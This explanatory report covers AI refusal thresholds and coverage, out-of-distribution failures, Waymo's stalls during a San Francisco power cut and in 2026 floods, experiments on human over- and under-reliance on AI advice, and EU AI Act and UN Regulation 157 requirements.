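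A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if low scores are associated with more errors. An accuracy figure means little without the corresponding coverage. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an eye-screening algorithm on 25,326 "gradable" images from Thai patients. Its results apply to images that were good enough to read, so a clinic also needs to know how many of its own images will be.

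In this invented example, a program examines 1,000 patients. Its confidence is at least 0.95 for 600 of them, and it is wrong on 6 of those. For another 200, its confidence is between 0.80 and 0.95, and it is wrong on 10. For the last 200, its confidence is between 0.50 and 0.80, and it is wrong on 40. Patients the program refuses go to a fallback, such as a specialist, which also fails some of them, either because the diagnosis is wrong or because they never make the trip. The last three columns count all patients, accepted or refused, who end up without a correct result.

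| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Patients failed if the fallback fails 2% | If it fails 10% | If it fails 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 1% | 14 | 46 | 126 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 2% | 20 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.50 (never refuses) | 100% | 5.6% | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The strictest threshold always has the lowest selective risk, but it is best only with the 2% fallback. With the 10% fallback the middle threshold is best, and with the 30% fallback the program should never refuse. The general rule is to refuse an input when the program is more likely to get it wrong than the fallback is to fail. A developer setting the threshold in a laboratory cannot apply this rule without knowing how many patients can reach a specialist.

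The calculation also assumes that a given confidence score corresponds to the same error rate in the clinic as in testing. Suppose a new camera raises the error rate in the program's most confident group from 1% to 10%. At the strictest threshold, the program would still accept 600 patients, but 60 of the results would be wrong instead of 6. Coverage would not change, so staff would have no sign of the problem.

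### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

A typical classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between its possible answers. The distance from anything in its training data does not enter the calculation. Imagine a very simple program that separates healthy from diseased eyes using one measurement, the amount of dark red in the picture. In training this measurement, r, ran from 0 to 10, and the program learned to put the boundary at 5. A common formula for its confidence is

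g = 1 / (1 + e^(−|r − 5|))

A picture with r = 5 gets a confidence of 50%, and one with r = 8 gets about 95%. A photograph of a dark red curtain might have r = 50, which gives a confidence so close to 100% that a computer would round it to 100%. This happens because the program has only two possible answers, and r = 50 is far past the 50% point on the diseased side. Real image classifiers use far more measurements, but many have the same weakness.

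Researchers have developed separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, called *out-of-distribution* inputs. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, describes some that compare a new input with the training data, some that look at how the model spreads its confidence over the possible answers, and others that examine quantities inside the model.

A curtain is easier to detect than a slightly blurred retina, so a detector's test score depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs researchers choose. Lohn also found that there may be no clear point at which a model stops being reliable. He degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring and darkening them, and tested five image-recognition models on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the pictures got worse. Those models are old, but if newer ones decline in the same way, any threshold for refusing inputs will let through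 some that the model gets wrong and block others that it would have got right. As with Tesla's camera alerts, a more sensitive detector also produces more false alarms.

Two recalls of Waymo's software in 2026 show that a car can fail to detect dangerous conditions, or detect them without preventing harm. In one recall, according to NHTSA, the software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, and Waymo planned an update so that it would detect when the car was in one. In the other recall, which concerned floods, the car had detected the danger.

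### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, according to its filing to the state's public utilities commission (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. The worker advises on the safest action but does not drive the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

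This worked for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, however, requests began to rise far above their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a manager later told city politicians that Waymo had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

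Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. The company says not all of these stops were at dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. A single car could stop several times, so the number of stranded cars may be lower than the 1,593 that some reports give.

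SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* also reports.

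Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but declined to tell the city how many there are for each car. A moderate rise in requests can overwhelm such a team. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 800 cars share 20 assistants, each of whom answers one request a minute. If each car needs help once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive every minute. The assistants keep up easily, and about 13 cars are standing still at any time. If requests rose by more than half, they would arrive faster than the assistants could answer them.

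Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask every half hour. If all 800 cars were driving, they would send about 27 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until 200 cars are standing still, each for ten minutes, and the 600 still driving send only 20 requests a minute. Doubling how often each car asks has multiplied the number of stationary cars by 15. With 40 assistants instead of 20, only about 26 cars would be stationary.

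Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis that stalled after the San Francisco power outage were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also suspects that parts of the industry manage their request queues badly, which can make delays spiral, though he is speculating about whether this applies to Waymo. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

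An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how many staff a fallback needs when one event can cause many requests at once. Waymo's requests came all at once because one event had affected hundreds of cars, and every car that waited could hold up traffic. Similarly, at least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in one Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). By contrast, when the Thai program rejects one eye photograph, the next is no harder to read.

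Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information, and they then request confirmation less often.

### Floods in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

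Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it applied an interim remedy that narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. A better response to water on the road would take longer, and NHTSA (2026) recorded the final remedy as still under development.

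Some Waymo cars still drove into floodwater under the new limits. In May, one stalled in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights, and another drove through flooded streets several times before leaving a journalist stranded. The company then paused service in six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

A storm on 18 November brought San Francisco 2.31 inches of rain, nearly its normal total for the month. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it suspended service only at about 11 am. By then some cars were stuck, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two that blocked traffic. The mayor counted at least five. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before staff remotely moved her car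 into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, Waymo acted earlier. It announced a pause on Sunday 22 November and stopped service at 4 am on Monday, after several days of talks with the city. The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

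### When there is no safe way to stop

Lohn argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs is of limited value when a system has no safe alternative to carrying on. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger has to swerve or keep going, however strange its inputs are. He adds that some military systems have no contact with an operator, and some cyber defence systems work too fast for a person to step in. He thinks developers of such systems have to measure how well the model performs on unfamiliar inputs, because it will have to act on them.

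The San Antonio accident supports part of this argument. The car detected the water but was programmed to slow down and continue. Stopping on a 40 mph road in heavy rain can also be dangerous, because the next driver may not see the car in time.

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot complete a trip. Smith has argued for years that the standard definition should set a minimum requirement for a safe stop. If a car pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it should arguably be classed as Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4, which must reach safety by itself. On that view, some of Waymo's cars in the power cut had no adequate fallback once the remote staff were overloaded.

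Lohn's own partial reply is that when a camera system detects that it is unreliable, the vehicle can switch to radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The vehicle then depends on fewer sensors, so this is safe only if the remaining ones are good enough and do not fail in the same conditions. Switching also does not help when every sensor works and the hard part is deciding what to do, as at a dark junction.

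A better approach is for operators to keep taxis in the depot when forecasts predict bad weather, since a taxi already in deep water has no good options. The two November storms suggest that this is practical, though a forecast can be wrong and a power cut may come without warning. For sudden events, cars need somewhere to go, and Waymo did eventually direct its fleet to pull over and park in San Francisco.

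A pause also has drawbacks for people who need to travel. Waymo told the city that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. If they kept even half of that advantage in heavy rain, moving their passengers into ordinary taxis would cause some extra injuries. The overall figure does not show whether the advantage holds in heavy rain, just as Tesla's overall crash rate does not show how its cars perform in fog. The drawbacks of a pause are smaller when the mayor urges people to avoid unnecessary travel, as San Francisco's did before the late November storms, because some of the trips will not happen anyway.

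### Pressure to loosen the threshold

People see refusals at once, but they don't see the errors that refusals prevent. A nurse has to explain each rejected photograph to the patient, and a stopped robotaxi visibly holds up traffic. In the example of the 1,000 patients, relaxing the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 would cut refusals from 400 to 200, which clinic staff would notice on the first morning. It would also produce ten more wrong results, which might not come to light for years.

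After the Thai study, Google's researchers and local staff began to design new ways of working. Nurses might use their own judgement in borderline cases, and Google might adjust the model to cope better with imperfect pictures. A model that became more accurate on dim pictures could accept more of them at no extra risk, but only lowering the quality threshold would raise coverage and probably selective risk too. A nurse who edits a rejected picture until the software accepts it also lowers the threshold, with an effect nobody has measured. British police forces pushed for a lower face-matching threshold when a stricter one gave them fewer leads.

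Waymo described its confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment and said it was refining them so that its cars could drive "more decisively" in power cuts. This change may well be right. The cars had crossed thousands of dark signals, and if remote staff nearly always approved the requests, making them added delay and very little safety. But Waymo's account of the power cut doesn't include the figures needed to judge the change, which are how often staff refused a request and how often a car that proceeded without one got into difficulty.

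SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that the flood accidents likely resulted from Waymo over-correcting an earlier problem. Some older Waymo cars had stopped in the middle of traffic because of small puddles, so the company may have made newer ones slow down without necessarily stopping. This is a guess, and the recall report gives no cause, but it is plausible because needless stops at puddles would annoy people daily, while the danger of not stopping would appear only during floods.

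An operator can resist this pressure by recording what happens to the inputs its system refuses. A clinic could send a random sample of rejected photographs to a specialist. If nearly all the eyes were healthy and the software's answers were right, the clinic could safely relax the threshold. If many of the answers were wrong, it would have evidence to show its nurses and a reason to spend money on darker rooms, eye drops or transport to the specialist.

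## Experiments on how people rely on AI with unfamiliar inputs

Crash reports, lawsuits and wrongful arrest cases document people relying on a failing system, but seldom people who saw that the output was wrong and rejected it, so they cannot show how often people over-rely. In an experiment, researchers know which of the system's answers are wrong and can count how often people accept or reject them. They can also randomly assign some people to work without the system, to measure how well people do alone.

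### Young defendants and short biographies

Most experiments on AI advice use test cases much like those in the model's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) added unfamiliar cases to three tasks, each with 1,296 online workers. In two of the tasks, people read a few facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial or would reoffend within two years. The models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, so younger ones were unfamiliar. In the third task, people read a short online biography and chose one of five professions. That model was trained only on biographies of 281 characters or more, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

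Each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group in six worked without any AI, which gives a comparison between people and the models:

| Task | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: AI alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

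Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tasks and 20% on the third. Young defendants were harder for both people and the models.

Three of the six groups could see the AI's answer while they decided. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, people who saw the AI's wrong answers generally gave those answers more often than people who did not, which is fairly direct evidence of overuse. But the AI's help did not lower overall accuracy. It made no significant difference in the two tasks about defendants, where people alone did little better than chance. It mostly raised accuracy in the profession task, because the model was still better than people on short biographies.

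It is less clear whether people relied on the AI less when a case was unfamiliar. In the release task, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on young defendants. Liu, Lai and Tan think people may have recognised that the AI was more likely to be wrong. However, agreement also fell among people who never saw the AI's answers and so could not have distrusted them. In the reoffending task, agreement fell significantly in every group that could not see the answers, but in only one of the three groups that could. Seeing the AI's answer may have kept people closer to it.

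In the profession task, people agreed with the AI slightly more on unfamiliar cases. The researchers suggest that the short biographies left people unsure of their own judgement, so they turned to the AI. According to Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2021) surprisingly found that people relied on the model more where it was worse. Uncertainty about their own judgement might explain that result too, but that is a guess. If it is right, people will rely on AI most in conditions that make the task harder for both them and the AI, such as fog or a blurred photograph.

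These experiments only loosely resemble courtroom decisions, because the participants were not judges, the median session lasted about nine minutes, and the models were simple. Liu, Lai and Tan also chose the cut-offs for age and length to make the models' accuracy drop sharply. They gave some participants an interactive tool for changing a defendant's details and seeing how the prediction changed. People with the tool rated the AI as more useful in the defendant tasks, but were no more accurate.

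### Corrections that are too similar

When an AI's answer is a number, people can adjust it rather than accept or reject it outright. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how well people adjust answers when only some cases resemble the training data.

Suppose an AI undervalues ordinary houses by $5,000 and unusual ones by $45,000. The ideal corrections are to add $5,000 to its estimates for ordinary houses and $45,000 to those for unusual ones. An estate agent who adds $25,000 to every estimate is wrong by $20,000 each time, relying too little on the AI for ordinary houses and too much for unusual ones. If b₁ and b₂ are the ideal corrections and c is the single correction a person applies, the two errors are |c − b₁| and |b₂ − c|. They add up to at least b₂ − b₁, so no choice of c makes both zero.

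The researchers expected people to make this mistake and called it naïve adjusting. In an online experiment, some participants saw only ordinary cases, some saw only unusual ones, and others saw a mixture. Participants who saw a mixture corrected the cases much less well, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind. In practice, unusual cases nearly always come mixed with ordinary ones.

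In a second experiment, the researchers showed people a warning on cases with values outside the range of the training data, an endorsement on cases with values inside it, or both. The warning reduced people's distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If these reductions applied to the mixed group in the first experiment, people who got both messages would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

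In principle, the endorsement adds no information to the warning, because a case without a warning must be an ordinary one. But the two together worked better than the warning alone, which suggests that people do not fully infer from a missing warning that a case is ordinary. For a car, this would favour a display that shows when the cameras are working well over one that lights up only when they are not, although nobody tested drivers.

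Inputs just outside the range, which the researchers call "fringeliers", can also cause problems. A model trained on houses of up to 300 square metres is probably almost as good at 305, so a warning there could prompt people to make a large, unnecessary correction. In a third experiment that included such cases, the messages still helped.

The warning messages were easy to get right because software can check whether a number lies within a range. It can't check a photograph of a foggy road that way, and a detector for such photographs will miss some bad ones and raise false alarms. The experiments show fairly well how people use accurate warnings, but not how long they would keep heeding warnings that are often wrong.

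### Other ways of telling people about the limits

Several other experiments suggest that information about an AI's weaknesses changes how people treat its answers. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which people saw health predictions with a score for how closely the input data resembled the training data. People trusted low-scoring predictions less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases.

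*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use information about an AI's reliability when that information is sometimes misleading. The researchers asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right on 32 of 40 cases. One group also saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and another saw how accurate it was for similar people. The researchers picked the eight wrong answers so that these figures were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Both groups were still better at judging when to trust the AI, and the figure for similar people seemed slightly more useful than the confidence score. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, unlike most users of a face search or a sepsis alarm.

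He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could help people understand how accurate a system was. But this understanding did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system or how well they performed.

People can also set limits on a system before they use it. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for when a model could be trusted to flag toxic comments, in effect defining its operational design domain. The rules made the flags more accurate, even for a model trained on a different kind of data, so the workers could identify some of the cases where that model was reliable. But with these rules, that model still did worse than simple keyword rules with no AI.

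### A problem chosen to defeat the model

Online workers have little expertise and little at stake, so Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) offer a useful contrast in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave about half of the consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was likely to get it wrong. This group had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in.

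Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer. With GPT-4, only 60% to 70% did, and the group that had first been trained to use it did worse. On average, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower with AI, so at least a fifth of the consultants who would have been right on their own ended up wrong. The other consultants worked on tasks within the model's ability, such as thinking up new products. On these tasks, those with AI worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% better.

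This is stronger evidence of harmful overuse than the experiment on defendants, because the consultants were good at the task without help. But the study used a single problem that the researchers picked to make the model fail, so 19 points is not an estimate of the usual loss. The study measured the consultants' answers, not how carefully they checked the AI's.

Models have become much better since 2023, and the best of them could probably now solve this problem. Consultants who use current models will get wrong answers mainly on harder problems. If they could not have solved those problems alone either, a wrong answer from the AI does less harm compared with working without it, but it is also harder to spot.

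AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues that in safety-critical work, bad AI predictions make experts perform worse. It also argues that an average gain can hide severe failures, as a low overall crash rate can hide a high one in fog.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

A consultant reads an answer and decides what to do with it, whereas a driver supervising an automated car has to watch for hours for a failure that may never come. Research on complacency deals with the driver's kind of task.

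In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several jobs at once in a flight simulation, including steering and managing fuel. An automatic system looked for faults, and participants had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching missed faults than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only job, both groups caught missed faults very efficiently.

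Uneven performance seems to have kept people alert, which is evidence against the idea that any partial decline in performance leads to overuse. However, the participants with the varying system saw it perform badly within minutes. A driver may encounter fog only a few times a month, usually without an accident, and the Patriot crew saw no sign that their system was performing badly.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a job, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they coped worse when the automation failed. This decline was largest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. This suggests that a nurse whose alarm shows a score is better prepared for failure than a driver whose car steers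 itself. But the analysis compared how much of the job the machine did, not how accurate it was, so it offers only indirect evidence about automation that becomes less accurate without failing completely.

### People who ignore good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 90% of the statements given a 90% chance of being true were true.

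With a calibrated estimate x, a person who simply follows the AI is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

At x = 0.9 or x = 0.1, the AI is right 90% of the time. When the AI was confident, people were right significantly less often than it was, so they would have done better to copy it. The researchers traced the problem almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. People gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own. At least 7.7% of their mistakes came from combining the two badly.

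People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, although this reduced their accuracy only slightly. People can therefore under-use an AI while also putting in less effort, so someone who seems to be resisting the AI may not be checking it.

The best arrangement in this experiment was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and to give the remaining statements to people. Also showing people the AI's estimates for those statements barely improved on this. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues updated the calculation for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People still received a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and the combination was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

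These results are a serious objection to the view that people generally trust AI too much. They do not seem limited to online workers, since MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes similarly disappointing results when Moehring gave AI to radiologists. But the case for letting the AI decide depends on calibration, which may not hold on unfamiliar inputs, as with the eye clinic's new camera. Letting the AI decide would then remove people from the decisions where their stubbornness would have helped.

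### When each pattern appears

Part of the conflict disappears if people adjust too little to circumstances. Suppose that somebody follows an AI's advice on 80% of cases, chosen at random, and is right 75% of the time alone. These figures are invented:

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the person always follows the AI | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the person never does | 75% | 75% |
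| Accuracy if the person follows it 80% of the time | 91% | 63% |

The same habit leads to under-use of AI in familiar cases (first column) and overuse in unfamiliar ones (second column). DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found this pattern with numerical corrections. Researchers who tested only familiar cases would conclude that people trust AI too little, and testing only unfamiliar cases would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

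People tend to stick to a firm opinion, as the fact-checkers did, and to adopt the machine's when they are unsure. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed how confidence also affects people's trust in a model. They had online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones on which most people felt sure of their answer, and the model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. Everyone then did the same ten further cases. Among people who had received no information about the model's accuracy, those whose model had agreed with them more often relied on it more in these cases.

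In a second experiment, the researchers told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then based their reliance on the model mostly on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had an effect.

Both habits could lead people to overuse AI outside the conditions it was designed for. If a legal chatbot gets famous cases right and obscure ones wrong, its answers will match a lawyer's wherever the lawyer has a firm opinion, so the lawyer will trust it on the obscure cases too. A published accuracy figure from tests inside the designed conditions may lead people to ignore even useful warning signs. But people will soon stop trusting a model that fails on easy cases. Behzad and colleagues cite research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

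It is hard to predict which pattern will hold in a new setting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested formulas for combining human and AI predictions by fitting them on all topics but one and then applying them to the topic left out. On some topics, the formula worked about as well as one fitted on that topic, or better, and on others it did worse. The researchers found these differences difficult to anticipate. Experiments on predictions about defendants or house prices may therefore be a poor guide to how drivers rely on AI in fog.

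### The size of the decline

An experiment testing whether partial degradation raises overuse has to vary how badly the system performs. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) varied both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed. According to Liu, Lai and Tan's summary, both affected trust. This supports the harm model's assumption that use rises with accuracy. It also suggests that people who can see a system's mistakes will use it less, which limits overuse.

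A study of recruiters comes closest to showing that better AI can lead to worse decisions. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of higher or lower quality and asked them to assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with the high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This would fit the rising side of the hump in the harm model. However, it is only one experiment, and it compared two systems of steady quality rather than following one system that got worse in use.

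By contrast, older research on alarms and similar aids found that imperfect aids often help. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) compared people's performance with the reliability of their aids across 20 studies. Above a reliability of about 70%, people generally did better with the aid than without it, and below that they did worse. People who abandoned a bad aid would have done no worse than people without one, so some must have kept using aids that were harming their work. The break-even point depends on how well people do without the aid. The consultants were right 84.5% of the time on their own, so a system with 80% accuracy could easily have been worse than none.

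Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, found that people monitored a system less well as its reliability increased. In the harm model, this means the share of missed errors, m, rises with accuracy.

There is reasonable evidence that people use accurate systems more and watch them less, and that they respond too weakly when unfamiliar cases are mixed with familiar ones. The evidence that harm peaks at a middle level of accuracy is much weaker. None of these experiments lowered one system's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by several amounts and measured both how often people used the system and how many errors they missed.

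An experiment on how often people miss an AI system's errors would need the most participants when the system is rarely wrong, which is also the most interesting case. To measure the share of missed errors to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 96 errors. If each participant makes 40 decisions, that takes about 5 people when the system is right half the time, 24 when it is right 90% of the time, and 240 when it is right 99% of the time. The real numbers would be higher, because some participants tend to miss many more errors than others. Participants would also need time to get used to a system that works. A driver may have had months of good experience with a driving system before the first dangerous fog, so experiments that last a few minutes could underestimate overuse.

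## Laws that tie a system to its intended use

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested warning people when a particular case lay outside the training data. Laws rarely require such specific warnings. In the American cases above, authorities mostly acted after the harm, by recalling driver-assistance software or fining lawyers. The FDA's guidance on clinical software is not binding.

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers and users of high-risk systems to write down what a system is for and keep to it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, requires the car to recognise when conditions are no longer suitable and to stop if the driver does not take over.

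### Purpose as a matter of documents

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, an organisation that uses it. *Article 3* (European Commission online edition) defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and sales materials and statements.

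Advertising therefore helps to define a system's intended purpose. If this definition had governed Tesla's software, the company's post about driving in whiteout conditions would have counted along with the manual.

A system's intended purpose can differ from its designed conditions because it depends on what the provider wrote rather than what the provider tested. If a company tests a program only on adults but advertises it for all patients, the program's intended purpose is wider than its designed conditions. The Act is meant to close this gap by requiring test data that suit the people the provider intends the system to be used on.

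*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. It overlaps only partly with overuse, which means relying on a system too much. A doctor who accepts every sepsis alert is overusing the alerts, but still for their intended purpose.

### Who has to do what under the AI Act

Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under listed EU safety laws, or its use can appear in a list called Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including law enforcement, employment and essential services, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s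 Draft Guidelines*.

The full Act, which the Council of the European Union (2024) published, gives providers of high-risk systems three duties that bear on overuse:

- *Risk management.* Under Article 9, the provider must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then through safeguards, and then through information and training.
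- *Instructions.* Under Article 13, the provider must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and known circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse.
- *Human oversight.* Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article mentions automation bias by name.

*Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the intended purpose. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately.

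The same article forbids police from making a decision based solely on a face search of recorded images if that decision harms someone's legal position. This resembles the first part of Detroit's settlement, but the settlement also bans arrests based on a line-up that directly follows a face search, and the article does not.

A deployer can also take on the much heavier duties of a provider. Under *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The company would have to assess, document and register the system before using it. The original provider must help, for instance by disclosing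 known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

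Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because a change in use alone does not end the exemption, a private hospital could start using an old, unchanged program on a new group of patients without bringing it under the high-risk rules.

### How a car enforces its own limits

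The AI Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle laws. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive instead of the person for long periods. The person may use the car's screen for other things, but must stay available to take over. Before a country approves a type of vehicle, the manufacturer has to show a testing body that the system does the following:

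1. *It checks the conditions before it starts.* The driver must be belted and available, the weather must be suitable, and the system must pass its own self-check. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.
2. *It recognises when it has reached a limit.* The system keeps checking for faults and for how far its sensors can detect objects. The manufacturer must declare which types of situation will make the system hand over.
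3. *It asks the driver to take over.* The request must include a visual signal and either a sound or something the driver can feel, such as vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent, and must include a warning that the driver can feel unless the car is standing still. Films and other entertainment on the car's screen stop at once.
4. *It keeps driving while it waits.* The system may slow down, but it must normally give the driver at least ten seconds. After a severe fault it may start to stop immediately.
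5. *It brings the car to a standstill.* It switches on the hazard lights, normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and aims for the safest place it can reach. The driver cannot switch the system back on until after restarting the engine.

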